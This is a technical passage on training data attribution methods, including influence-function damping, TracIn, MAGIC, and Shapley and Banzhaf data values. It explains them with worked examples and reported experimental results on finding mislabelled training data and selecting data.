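The amount of damping can matter as much as the choice of method. Wang and colleagues tried many settings for several methods, scoring each with 50 retrained models. In one test, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of an ordinary influence function. Bae and colleagues found that more damping makes the calculation more accurate, but the quantity being calculated then differs more from the effect of retraining, so the best value is a compromise.

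Settings also affect each other. Park and colleagues were puzzled that TRAK sometimes did worse when they kept more numbers per gradient, since this preserves more information. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to damping. With 8,192 numbers per gradient and little damping, TRAK did poorly, but with enough damping, keeping more numbers helped. Comparing methods at their default settings may therefore rank them wrongly.

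The stage of training at which the gradients are taken also matters. Gradients from the fifth pass through the data gave the best LDS for a simple network on handwritten digits, but worked badly for a larger network on photographs. More training sometimes lowered the LDS, which is surprising because the theory assumes that training has finished. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this.

In most of machine learning, a developer would try several settings and keep whichever does best on a validation set. Here, finding out which setting does best requires the retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid. For damping, Wang and colleagues offer a rule that needs only the finished model. They take the gradient g of the model's output on a validation example and a matrix F that approximates the Hessian, and compute

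ξ = t₂ ÷ √(t₁t₃), where tₖ = g · (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F g.

I is the identity matrix, so adding λI increases the curvature by λ in every direction. ξ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when λ is much larger than the curvature. λ is chosen to bring the average ξ over the validation examples closest to 0.5.

In six tests, with models ranging from logistic regression to a network that generates music, this rule gave a much better LDS than no damping and often came close to the best value. Its mathematical justification relies on assumptions that do not always hold. The figure of 0.5 comes from experiment, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. The rule covers only damping, so a developer still has to guess how far to compress the gradients and which stage of training to take them from.

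## Does tracing the whole training run help?

An influence function uses only the finished model. By then the model may have memorised a bad example, which can make the example's gradient so small that it looks harmless. TracIn and MAGIC use the record of training instead. TracIn adds up the effect an example had each time the model trained on it. MAGIC also accounts for how every later update changed those effects.

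### Adding up the updates

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracking Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the ideal case that TracIn starts from. A model learns from one training point at a time, and the loss on a validation example v is recorded before and after every update. A point's influence on v is the total fall in v's loss over all the updates that used that point. If v's loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 during training, the influences of all the training points add up to 1.5.

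Real training uses batches of points, and nobody records the loss on every possible v. TracIn therefore estimates each fall from gradients. An update on point z moves the parameters by −η ∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the updates. Multiplying this by the slope of v's loss shows that the loss falls by about

η ∇L(v, θ) · ∇L(z, θ).

The result is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that learning z also improves the model on v, and negative when learning z makes the model worse on v.

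Saving the parameters after every update would take too much space, so TracIn uses checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save at intervals anyway:

TracIn(z, v) = the sum of ηᵢ ∇L(v, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ) over all checkpoints i.

Tracing the training run doesn't require a Hessian or a model that has reached a minimum of the loss. Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the gradient estimate for single updates and the actual change in loss on a small network for handwritten digits.

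TracIn can also detect a damaging record that has a duplicate, which leave-one-out retraining can miss because the other copy still affects the model. Both copies have the same gradient at every checkpoint, so they get the same TracIn score. But the score describes the record's effect during training and doesn't predict the effect of removing one copy, which might be zero.

### Why wrong labels influence themselves

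Setting v equal to z gives a point's self-influence, which is the sum of η times the squared length of the point's gradient. Calculating it requires no validation set.

As with the area under the margin, the correctly labelled cats push the model's prediction for a cat labelled "dog" towards "cat", so the gradient for that photograph stays large until the model memorises it. In the last layer of a two-class network, the squared length of the gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A photograph whose label gets a probability of 10% therefore has 81 times the self-influence of one whose label gets 90%, if the two are otherwise alike.

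To test this, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the wrong class that a trained model rated most likely. They then trained a network on the altered data and used TracIn to rank the images by self-influence. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and one other method. A reviewer using TracIn's ranking would have had to look at 10,000 images to find about 4,000 errors. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged influence functions, because the Hessian for the whole network required too much computation and the researchers used only the last layer. TracIn also used only the last layer, but it doesn't depend on the Hessian.

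On handwritten digits with 20% of the labels wrong, Panda and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their method was only 0.05% better than TracIn at finding the errors and 3.8% better than influence functions.

Saved checkpoints help most when the model has memorised the errors. Li, Fan and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen wrong label ranked above a randomly chosen right one. Across 22 image tests, the figure was 83% for self-influence in the finished model and 94% for self-influence summed over five checkpoints (TracIn). TracIn scored only 76% on text classification. It also did worse when the wrong labels named similar classes, scoring 91% on CIFAR-10 and 71% on CIFAR-100. The researchers' own detector, which needs only the finished model, did about as well as TracIn on the 22 image tests and clearly better on the similar classes, at 99% and 94%. So part of what the checkpoints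 add is also available from the finished model.

### Odd examples are harder to find

In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) planted anomalies as well as wrong labels. The anomalies included pictures of clothes among handwritten digits, images with altered brightness or added stripes, and a class with very few examples in a table of data. They calculated TracIn scores and combined them in four ways. One was self-influence, and the other three used each training point's influence on a trusted validation set.

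Self-influence was the best at finding labels changed at random. It did worse when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and much worse when all the errors were in one class. None of the four combinations reliably found the anomalies.

The pictures of clothes show one reason. The researchers had labeled them all as the same digit, and the models learned to classify them with 100% accuracy. A group of foreign images that look alike and share a label is easy to learn, so its gradients don't stand out for long. The models got almost all of the rare-class examples wrong, but self-influence summed over the whole run still missed them in datasets with several classes. In one of these datasets, self-influence from the first pass through the data alone found every example of the rare class, but adding the later checkpoints hid that signal.

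The simplest measure of harm, which adds up a training point's influence on every validation example, did worst. A point that helps with some examples and hurts on others can score near zero, and it may really be harmless on average even if its label is wrong. A high self-influence score means that a point is hard for the model to learn from the rest of the data, not that it does harm, so it is a reason for a person to look at the point but not enough reason to delete it.

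### What later updates do to an effect

TracIn leaves out what happens after an update. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The learning rate is ½, so each update moves θ halfway towards x. The model trains on 10 and then on 2:

0 → 5 → 3.5

The update on the 10 raised θ by 5, but the second update halved that effect. Without the 10, the second update would have moved θ from 0 to 1, so removing the 10 lowers the final value by only 2.5.

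In a larger model trained with plain gradient updates, each later update multiplies an earlier example's effect on the weights by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss on that update's batch. The effect shrinks in directions where the loss curves gently upwards and grows where it curves downwards. Several methods multiply an example's gradient by the factors from all later updates, usually with an approximate Hessian.

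*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines where such methods go wrong. A major error is that they assume plain gradient updates, while most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. The researchers derived a version for AdamW and compared its predictions with the actual effect of leaving one training example out of one update. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For a model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest.

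The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of updates left after the model saw a point. Each update adds a small error to the straight-line estimate, and later updates carry it forward. The methods were therefore most accurate for points the model saw near the end of training.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative of the model's final output with respect to each training point's weight by differentiating through every training update. This derivative is an influence function in the original sense, but for the actual training run instead of an idealised minimum. The researchers fix the starting parameters and the data order, so training randomness adds no irreducible error.

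The calculation runs backwards. In the example with the numbers 10 and 2, the output is the final value of θ. Raising θ by 1 at the end raises the output by 1, but raising it by 1 before the update on the 2 raises the output by only ½. The update on the 10 moved θ by 5, so the 10 gets a score of ½ × 5 = 2.5. The update on the 2 moved θ by −1.5 and no update followed it, so the 2 gets a score of −1.5. Removing either number changes the output by exactly its score, with the sign reversed.

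For a real network, the algorithm keeps track of how sensitive the output is to everything that carries over from one update to the next, including the running averages in AdamW. Starting at the last update, it repeats two steps:

1. Calculate how much each point in the batch affected the output through this update, and add this to the point's score.
2. Calculate how sensitive the output is to the state of the model before this update, and move back to the previous one.

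The backward pass requires the model's state at every update. An algorithm called REPLAY saves a few of these states and recomputes the others as needed. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), REPLAY still takes clearly more computing time than training the model once, partly because the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training did not yet exist for this kind of calculation.

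Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier method. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude. Part of the gap may arise because the test used a single training run, while the earlier methods aim to predict the average model over many runs.

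The predictions get worse as more data is removed. In the two-number example, the scores predict that removing both points would leave θ at 3.5 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 2.5, but it would actually stay at 0, because each score is correct only while the other point is still in the training data. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reran MAGIC on CIFAR-10 and got an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed.

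### When training is not smooth

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in a point's weight makes only a small change in the derivative. Raising the weight by 2%, for example, should change the output by about twice as much as raising it by 1%. Otherwise the derivative at the current weights is little use for predicting what happens when a point's weight falls to zero.

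Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard ways of training are not smooth, though developers can often find a smooth variant. AdamW, for example, divides by the square root of a running average, v, and the slope of √v becomes infinite as v approaches zero. Replacing √v with √(v + c), for a small constant c, keeps the slope finite, but it also changes how the model learns. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with an 86-million-parameter language model. With c = 0, the scores were not finite numbers, and with c = 0.000001, the LDS was 0.96. With c = 0.0001, the model no longer learned the intended arithmetic.

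Another workaround is to train for a few hundred updates first and apply MAGIC only to the rest. The scores then leave out the effects of the data used in those first updates.

### Asking many questions at once

Each backward replay scores every training point on a single measure of the model. In practice, a replay takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Scoring the training data separately for 500 test images would therefore take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

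One replay is enough to find which training points raise the average loss on a validation set, because the average is a single number. Compute becomes a concern when a developer wants to know why a model gets each of many answers wrong, since each answer needs its own replay.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of replays by mixing questions. If a replay measures the sum of the losses on two test images, each training point's score is the sum of its scores for the two images. If both images show similar planes, the two sets of scores are probably alike, so one can learn a good deal about each set from the sum. After every replay, one extra forward pass through training shows how closely each question's own scores match the mixture's scores. The researchers then estimate each question's scores as the best combination of the measured mixtures' scores.

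They offer two ways of choosing the mixtures. MAGE minimises the total error in the scores, which favours the few questions on which training points have large effects. SPELL weights every question equally, so it usually gets a better LDS. The table shows the LDS for 500 questions when 1% of the data is missing. The language model had 92 million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned it on passages from simple short stories.

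| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixtures | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC, one question at a time | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beats random mixtures, but it still loses about half of MAGIC's accuracy when it cuts the number of replays to a fifth. MAGE did better at what it was designed to do. With 100 replays on CIFAR-10, its error was 16% of the size of the true scores, but its LDS was only 0.34.

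### A test on training from scratch

MAGIC's best results come from fairly short runs, such as fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested it on language models that they trained from scratch, using *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a software library that includes the first open-source version of MAGIC. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats:

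- worked examples, which write out a two-step problem with its intermediate results
- single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- the same kinds of two-step problem explained in words
- the same kinds of problem written as computer code.

The test was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in the training data. The larger model, with 152 million parameters, eventually solved all 200.

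MAGIC failed on the full training run of the 86-million-parameter model. The sensitivity that the algorithm carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each of 30,518 updates. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and the usual 32-bit number format only holds values up to about 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers.

Lee and colleagues then clipped the sensitivity, scaling it down whenever it became too large. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, and two unrelated rankings of 12 items have a correlation above 0.2 about a quarter of the time, so the clipped scores may be no better than chance.

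Short windows worked much better. The researchers took a saved checkpoint of the 152-million-parameter model, trained it for 100 more updates on new data, and scored only that data. They did this at four points, from before the model could solve any test problems to when it could solve most of them. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the one where the model had just begun to solve problems. In one series of tests on the smaller model, the LDS ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 for windows of 100 updates, and was 0.28 for 200 updates and −0.08 for 400.

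For comparison, the researchers scored the data by multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, the simplest form of TracIn. The LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21, so following the later updates made a large difference even over a short window. TracIn with many checkpoints might have done better, but they did not test it.

### Rankings that change from run to run

The high scores for short windows hold only for the run in which Lee and colleagues measured them. They scored the same 512-token blocks of text in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, and the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the random seed gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.08. The 5% of blocks with the most extreme scores in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance.

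The patterns by type of data did carry over. For most of the time the larger model was learning arithmetic, worked examples and single facts were two to three times as common among the most influential blocks as in the data overall, while web text was less than a quarter as common. But each kind of arithmetic data was about as common among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful, so the pattern can be used to find data that strongly affects the model, but not to tell whether that data is good or bad.

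The researchers deleted each type in turn, trained a model for eight passes over the remaining data, and counted how many test problems it solved.

| What they deleted | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |
| Some of the web text | 163 |

The last row is hard to interpret because deleting web text also increased the share of arithmetic. The worked examples also had an advantage because the test used their format. Even so, a developer who deleted the blocks scored as most harmful would have removed worked examples at more than twice the normal rate in the early windows, although the model could not learn the task without them.

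### Cleaning data for the next run

A forecast for one run can help explain the model that run produced, if the developer kept the checkpoints and the data order. It also applies to a new run that repeats every random choice and leaves out only the suspect points. But developers usually train a new model to change something, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, changing the batch size alone scrambled the rankings. Deleting the points that scored worst in one run would then mostly remove points that had scored badly by chance.

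Averaging the scores over many random seeds would give the average effect instead, and the number of runs this takes depends on how much the runs agree. Suppose that each run's score for a point is the point's average effect plus independent noise, and that the scores from two runs have a correlation of r. The average over m runs then has a correlation with the true average effect of

√(mr ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)).

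The table uses two values of r within the range that Lee and colleagues found.

| Runs averaged | r = 0.09 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Each replay takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so averaging 40 replays would take as much as 120 to 200 runs. This is far less than leave-one-out retraining requires, because each replay scores every point, but it is still too much for a large language model. If r is zero, averaging cannot help, because the points have no consistent effects. The estimate also assumes that replays work over a full training run, which they did not for the 86-million-parameter model.

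A wrong label is easier to act on because it stays wrong whatever the random seed. If self-influence flags one and a reviewer confirms the error, the reviewer can correct it for every later run. Patterns by type of data can also guide the next run, if the developer tests a deletion before relying on it.

*GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying recorded demonstrations. It estimates how giving each demonstration more or less weight would change the model's performance on the target task, and uses these estimates to guide further rounds of data collection.

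Developers can also choose the data while the model is training. Deng and colleagues drew random candidates at each update, estimated how each would affect the validation loss a few updates later, and trained on the best ones. In four tests on handwritten digits and a language model, this matched or beat scoring a complete run and retraining on the selected data. The best number of updates to look ahead depended on the learning rate. For one digit classifier, it was 5 at the highest rate and 25 at the lowest.

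## What do Shapley values add?

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training point's effect when all the other data is present. It can miss points, such as duplicates, whose effect shows only when some of the other data is absent. The Shapley value averages a point's contribution over subsets of the training data of every size. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together.

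Researchers first applied the Shapley value to training data partly to decide how to pay the people who supplied it. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a data market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the researchers needed a rule for dividing the money among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou also proposed using the Shapley value to value training data that year, and they used it to look for bad data as well.

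### Credit on arrival

Suppose that training points arrive in a random order and someone retrains the model after each arrival. Each point gets credit for the change in the score when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, which works out as

φ(z) = (1/n) × the sum, for k from 0 to n − 1, of the average of U(S with z) − U(S) over all sets S of k other points.

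A harmful point tends to get a negative Shapley value. The leave-one-out figures below use the same sign convention, so they measure what a point adds to the rest of the data.

For example, suppose a model is 50% accurate with no training data and 80% accurate with point A, point B or both. Adding a third point, C, always lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
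|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 15 | 15 | −10 |
| **Leave-one-out** | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Both methods find C, but a developer who deleted everything with a leave-one-out score of zero would remove both A and B and lose 30 points of accuracy.

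Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total gain. Here 15 + 15 − 10 = 20, the rise from 50% to 70%.
- Symmetry: two points that make the same difference to every subset have the same value.
- Null player: a point that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if the score is the sum of two scores, a point's value is the sum of its values for each.

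A point's Shapley value does not predict what happens when a developer deletes that point. Point A has a value of 15, but deleting it from the full dataset changes nothing. A point that helps small datasets a lot but slightly damages the full one can still have a positive value.

### How many training runs?

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every subset, and n points have 2ⁿ subsets. Three points need 8 scores, 20 need about a million, and 1,000 need about 10³⁰¹. Ghorbani and Zou calculated exact values only for artificial datasets of 4 to 14 points.

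For larger datasets, they use Monte Carlo sampling, drawing random orders and averaging the credit each point receives. Each order takes up to n training runs. To reduce that number, they use truncation, which means they stop training once the score is within a small tolerance of the full dataset's score and give the remaining points in that order zero credit. On the tiny datasets, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the exact values. On larger artificial datasets, training on only the first quarter of each order gave a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the values from complete orders.

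Truncation assumes that points added late make little difference. This is usually true, but a point that does harm only when the dataset is nearly complete would get zero credit in those cases.

Even with truncation, the method needs too many runs for a large dataset. According to Jia and colleagues, the number of runs sampling needs for a given accuracy grows as n² log n. Ignoring constants, that is 7 million runs for 1,000 points and 27 billion for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They offer a faster method that trains on random subsets and uses each result to compare many pairs of points. The number of runs it needs grows as n(log n)², which is about 6 million for CIFAR-10, again ignoring constants.

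The datasets that Ghorbani and Zou searched for wrong labels were therefore small. One had 3,000 emails with 600 wrong labels, and the other two had 1,000 pictures each, of flowers and of clothes, with 100 wrong labels in each set. They used a different type of model for each dataset. With Shapley values, they found the errors in fewer checks than with leave-one-out, which did reasonably well on the flowers but about as badly as random checking on the emails and clothes.

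They also tried messier data, 1,155 pictures of skin lesions from a Google image search. They deleted the pictures with negative Shapley values and weighted the rest in proportion to their values. Accuracy on pictures taken and labelled by experts rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. They calculated the values using a separate set of expert pictures, so the method needed some trusted data.

### Why the ranking changes from run to run

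Training randomness affects Shapley values almost as badly as leave-one-out scores. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) calculated both for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values. Fewer than 10% of the images that ranked in the top half in one run did so in all five.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 2,000 images raise accuracy from 10% to 60%, an average of 0.025 percentage points per image. If the accuracy of models trained on the same data has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the rule for leave-one-out runs, 8(s/d)², requires 12,800 random orders for a typical value to equal two standard errors. At 2,000 runs per order, that is about 26 million training runs, even if an image's effect didn't depend on its place in the order.

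Changing how much weight each subset size gets can reduce the noise. This breaks the efficiency axiom, which fixes what the values add up to, but finding bad points requires only a ranking. Economists call the formulas that satisfy the other three axioms semivalues. Many semivalues exist, although Ghorbani and Zou wrote that those three axioms determine the formula up to a constant.

Beta Shapley, which Kwon and Zou introduced in 2021, has two settings that shift the weight towards small or large subsets. One point usually has a larger effect in a small subset than in a large one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise. *Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) uses only small subsets and reports that this works as well as the Shapley value in practice.

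Wang and Jia chose the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1964 to measure voting power. It gives every subset the same weight. Most subsets contain about half of the data, so medium-sized subsets get most of the weight. The table shows how each method divides the weight among subset sizes when there are ten other points.

| Method | Weight on having none of the others | Weight on having five | Weight on having all ten |
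|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 0.1% | 5.6% | 28.6% |
| Shapley | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 28.6% | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Banzhaf | 0.1% | 24.6% | 0.1% |

With ten other points, the Shapley value puts 9.1% of its weight on the one subset that contains all of them and another 9.1% on the empty subset, so a single unlucky training run can move it noticeably. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over all 1,024 subsets.

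Wang and Jia prove that this makes the Banzhaf value the most robust semivalue by one measure. The measure is the smallest disturbance to the scores that could reverse the order of two points when one contributes more than the other at every subset size. With 20 points, that disturbance is 13 times as large for the Shapley value as for leave-one-out, and 512 times as large for the Banzhaf value. The proof covers the worst possible noise, which ordinary training may never produce, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment the rank correlation between runs did rise to 0.856.

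Banzhaf values also take less computation to estimate than Shapley values. A researcher trains models on random subsets of the data, including each point with probability ½. A point's value is the average score of the models trained on it minus the average score of the others, so every model helps estimate every point's value. This is equivalent to fitting Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels on random halves without the penalty that pushes weights to zero. Both methods hide duplicates, whereas the Shapley value divides the harm done by ten copies of a record equally among them.

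### A test with flipped labels

To see whether stability helps with detection, Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and trained neural networks on them. Each method flagged the 10% of points with the lowest values. The table shows the share of flipped labels each method caught, for five of the datasets and on average. Random flagging would catch 10%.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
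|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 9% | 15% | 22% |
| Click (online adverts) | 10% | 12% | 21% |
| Vehicle (sensor readings) | 12% | 41% | 45% |
| Fraud (card payments) | 16% | 65% | 47% |
| Wind (weather readings) | 7% | 57% | 36% |
| Average of all 13 | 12% | 35% | 33% |

Wang and Jia conclude that the Banzhaf value did best overall. It came first on six datasets, more than any other method. The Shapley value caught slightly more errors on average, because it led by wide margins on a few datasets. A version of Beta Shapley that gives more weight to small subsets came first on three datasets. Beta Shapley was numerically unstable on datasets of 1,000 points or more, so they could not use it on the image collections.

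Catching 22% of the flipped labels on CIFAR-10 is a poor result for so many training runs. In Pickler and colleagues' tests, confident learning and the area under the margin caught more than three quarters of the random errors in CIFAR-10 with far less computation. The comparison is uneven because Wang and Jia used small subsets of the image collections in their experiments.

The choice of score may explain some of the misses. Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-SHAPLEY*, point out that a mislabelled point can make a model worse on the class named by its label and better on another class, leaving overall accuracy unchanged or even higher. They replace accuracy with

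(correct answers in the point's own class) × e^(correct answers in other classes),

where both counts are shares of the whole validation set. Suppose each share starts at 0.30. One point raises the own-class share to 0.32. Another lowers it to 0.29 but raises the other share to 0.33. Both add 2 points of accuracy, but the new score rises by 0.027 for the first and falls by 0.002 for the second. In tests with nine datasets and four classifiers, Schoch and colleagues found that this beat earlier Shapley methods in almost every case.

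### Shapley values within one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which avoids retraining. It divides up the credit for each update instead of the credit for the finished model. The division is based on how much the loss on a validation example v would have fallen if the update had used only some of the points in the batch. A point's total value is the sum of its Shapley values over all the updates.

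Because each update is small, a straight-line estimate of the fall in loss is fairly accurate. For a subset S of the batch, the estimate is

η × the sum of ∇L(v, θ) · ∇L(z, θ) over the points z in S.

The formula is a sum, so a point adds the same amount whichever other points are in S. Its Shapley value for the update is therefore its own term, which can be computed without going through the subsets. The result is TracIn's formula, applied at every update instead of at a few checkpoints. On GPT-2, the estimated fall in loss was usually within 10% of the true fall. A second version, which adds curvature to capture some of the interaction between points in the same batch, was usually within 4%.

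The sum still requires the product of two gradients for every training point. Like EK-FAC, the method uses the fact that a layer's gradient combines the signal entering the layer with the error signal coming back. To multiply two gradients, software can multiply the two entering signals, multiply the two error signals, and then multiply the results. For a simple layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. With enough memory, the method runs about as fast as ordinary training.

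That took little enough compute to value the data while training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection that had already been filtered. About 16% of the text got a negative value, and much of it was noisy. Training without it made the model learn faster and perform better. This probably removed some good text too, since a passage with almost no effect can get a value slightly below zero by chance.

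In-Run Data Shapley takes little compute because it estimates something simpler than the original Shapley value does. It measures effects at each update to the actual model, which has already learned from everything before that update, and never estimates how the model would have turned out with less data. Like TracIn, it ignores how later updates change those effects. Its values also describe a single run, so they have the same drawback as MAGIC's for anyone cleaning data for the next run. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also notes that the developer must have the validation data before training starts. Finding the source of a fault discovered after release therefore requires replaying the training.

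Like the methods that Deng and colleagues examined, the formula assumes plain gradient updates, so it is unreliable for Adam, the algorithm that AdamW is based on. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula's values had a correlation with true contributions under Adam of only 0.11 in one comparison and 0.74 in another. The paper's corrected version had a correlation above 0.99, and training with it ran at about 95% of normal speed.

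Ding and colleagues argue more broadly that a point's value depends on the training algorithm. As evidence, they retrained models on random subsets with each of two algorithms and found a correlation of 0.06 between the two sets of Shapley values. But noise alone could produce a correlation that low, since Wang and Jia found almost no agreement between Shapley values from runs that differed only in their random seed.

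### Can high values pick a good dataset?

If low values mark bad data, a developer might train only on the points with the highest values. In published experiments, this has sometimes worked well and sometimes done no better than picking at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

They argue that n values cannot hold all the information in 2ⁿ scores, so very different situations can produce the same values. In an example adapted from theirs, a model must recognise cats, dogs and horses, and three people offer photographs. In one case, the first person has only cats, the second only dogs and the third only horses. In another, the first and second both have cats and dogs, and the third has horses. Each person has a Shapley value of ⅓ in both cases, so a buyer cannot tell from the values which case applies. A buyer who can afford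 two collections can choose any pair in the first case, but in the second should buy the third person's collection and only one of the other two, which cover the same animals.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove a general limit on any rule that compares two datasets using only Shapley values. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first dataset is at least as good as the second, plus its worst-case chance when the second is better, cannot exceed 1. A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1. The same limit applies to leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values.

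This result covers every conceivable pattern of scores, and real data is more orderly. The same researchers prove that selection works when the data is a mixture of clean and bad points, provided that swapping a bad point for a clean one never lowers the score. If k points are clean, the k points with the highest values then form the best possible dataset of that size. In their main experiments, which used logistic regression, high-valued subsets of clean data did about as well as random subsets. When many labels were wrong, the high-valued subsets matched or beat the best of 50,000 random ones. This is encouraging for detection, but the swapping condition can fail when a faulty record is one of the few examples of a small group.

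Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, reply that the trouble comes from boiling each point down to one number. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for every validation example. This needs no extra training, because the same runs already show which examples each model got right. NASH then builds up the dataset one point at a time, choosing whichever point most increases

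the sum of 1 − e^(−λs) over all validation examples,

where s is the total value of the chosen points for that example and λ is a constant. The curve flattens as s grows, so there is little to gain from helping an example that already has plenty of support.

In the second photograph case, the first two people each have a value of ½ for cats and ½ for dogs, and the third has a value of 1 for horses. With λ = 1 and one validation picture of each animal, the first person adds 0.79 and the third adds 0.63, so NASH picks the first person. The second person would then add only 0.48, less than the third person's 0.63, so NASH picks the third next and covers all three animals.

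In Tian and colleagues' experiments, NASH beat both random choice and ordinary Shapley selection at every dataset size they tried, with and without added label errors. This does not contradict the earlier proof, which covers only rules that use one value per point. NASH assumes that a training point either always helps or always hurts a given validation example, and Tian and colleagues report few exceptions. But NASH is designed to choose a good subset, so a point it leaves out may be good but redundant.

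### How large are the experiments?

Most tests that retrain models use a few thousand data points. Tian and colleagues went as far as fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on short classification tasks, but they used a fast approximation instead of retraining. As far as they know, this matches the largest scale in research on computing Shapley values more efficiently.

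Larger datasets require a looser definition of a contribution. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) valued 160,800 preference pairs in 9.7 hours on one chip, and they estimate that retraining would have taken at least 2,600 hours. For each pair, they put similar pairs into a language model's prompt, one at a time, and measured how much each example changed the probability of the original pair's recorded preference. This method leaves out the combined effect of several examples. It also measures how a model uses an example in its prompt, which may differ from what the model would learn by training on it.

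The scores still helped find errors. In a second dataset, where people had graded answers from 0 to 4, Song and colleagues looked for pairs of similar answers with opposite grades. A stronger language model confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 pairs that the scores had flagged, compared with 4 of 70 drawn from the rest.

### Paying for data and finding bad data

The axioms matter more for payment than for detecting bad data, where a reviewer needs only a ranking of the examples. A market has to pay out exactly the money it takes in, which the efficiency axiom guarantees, and people who contribute equally expect equal pay.

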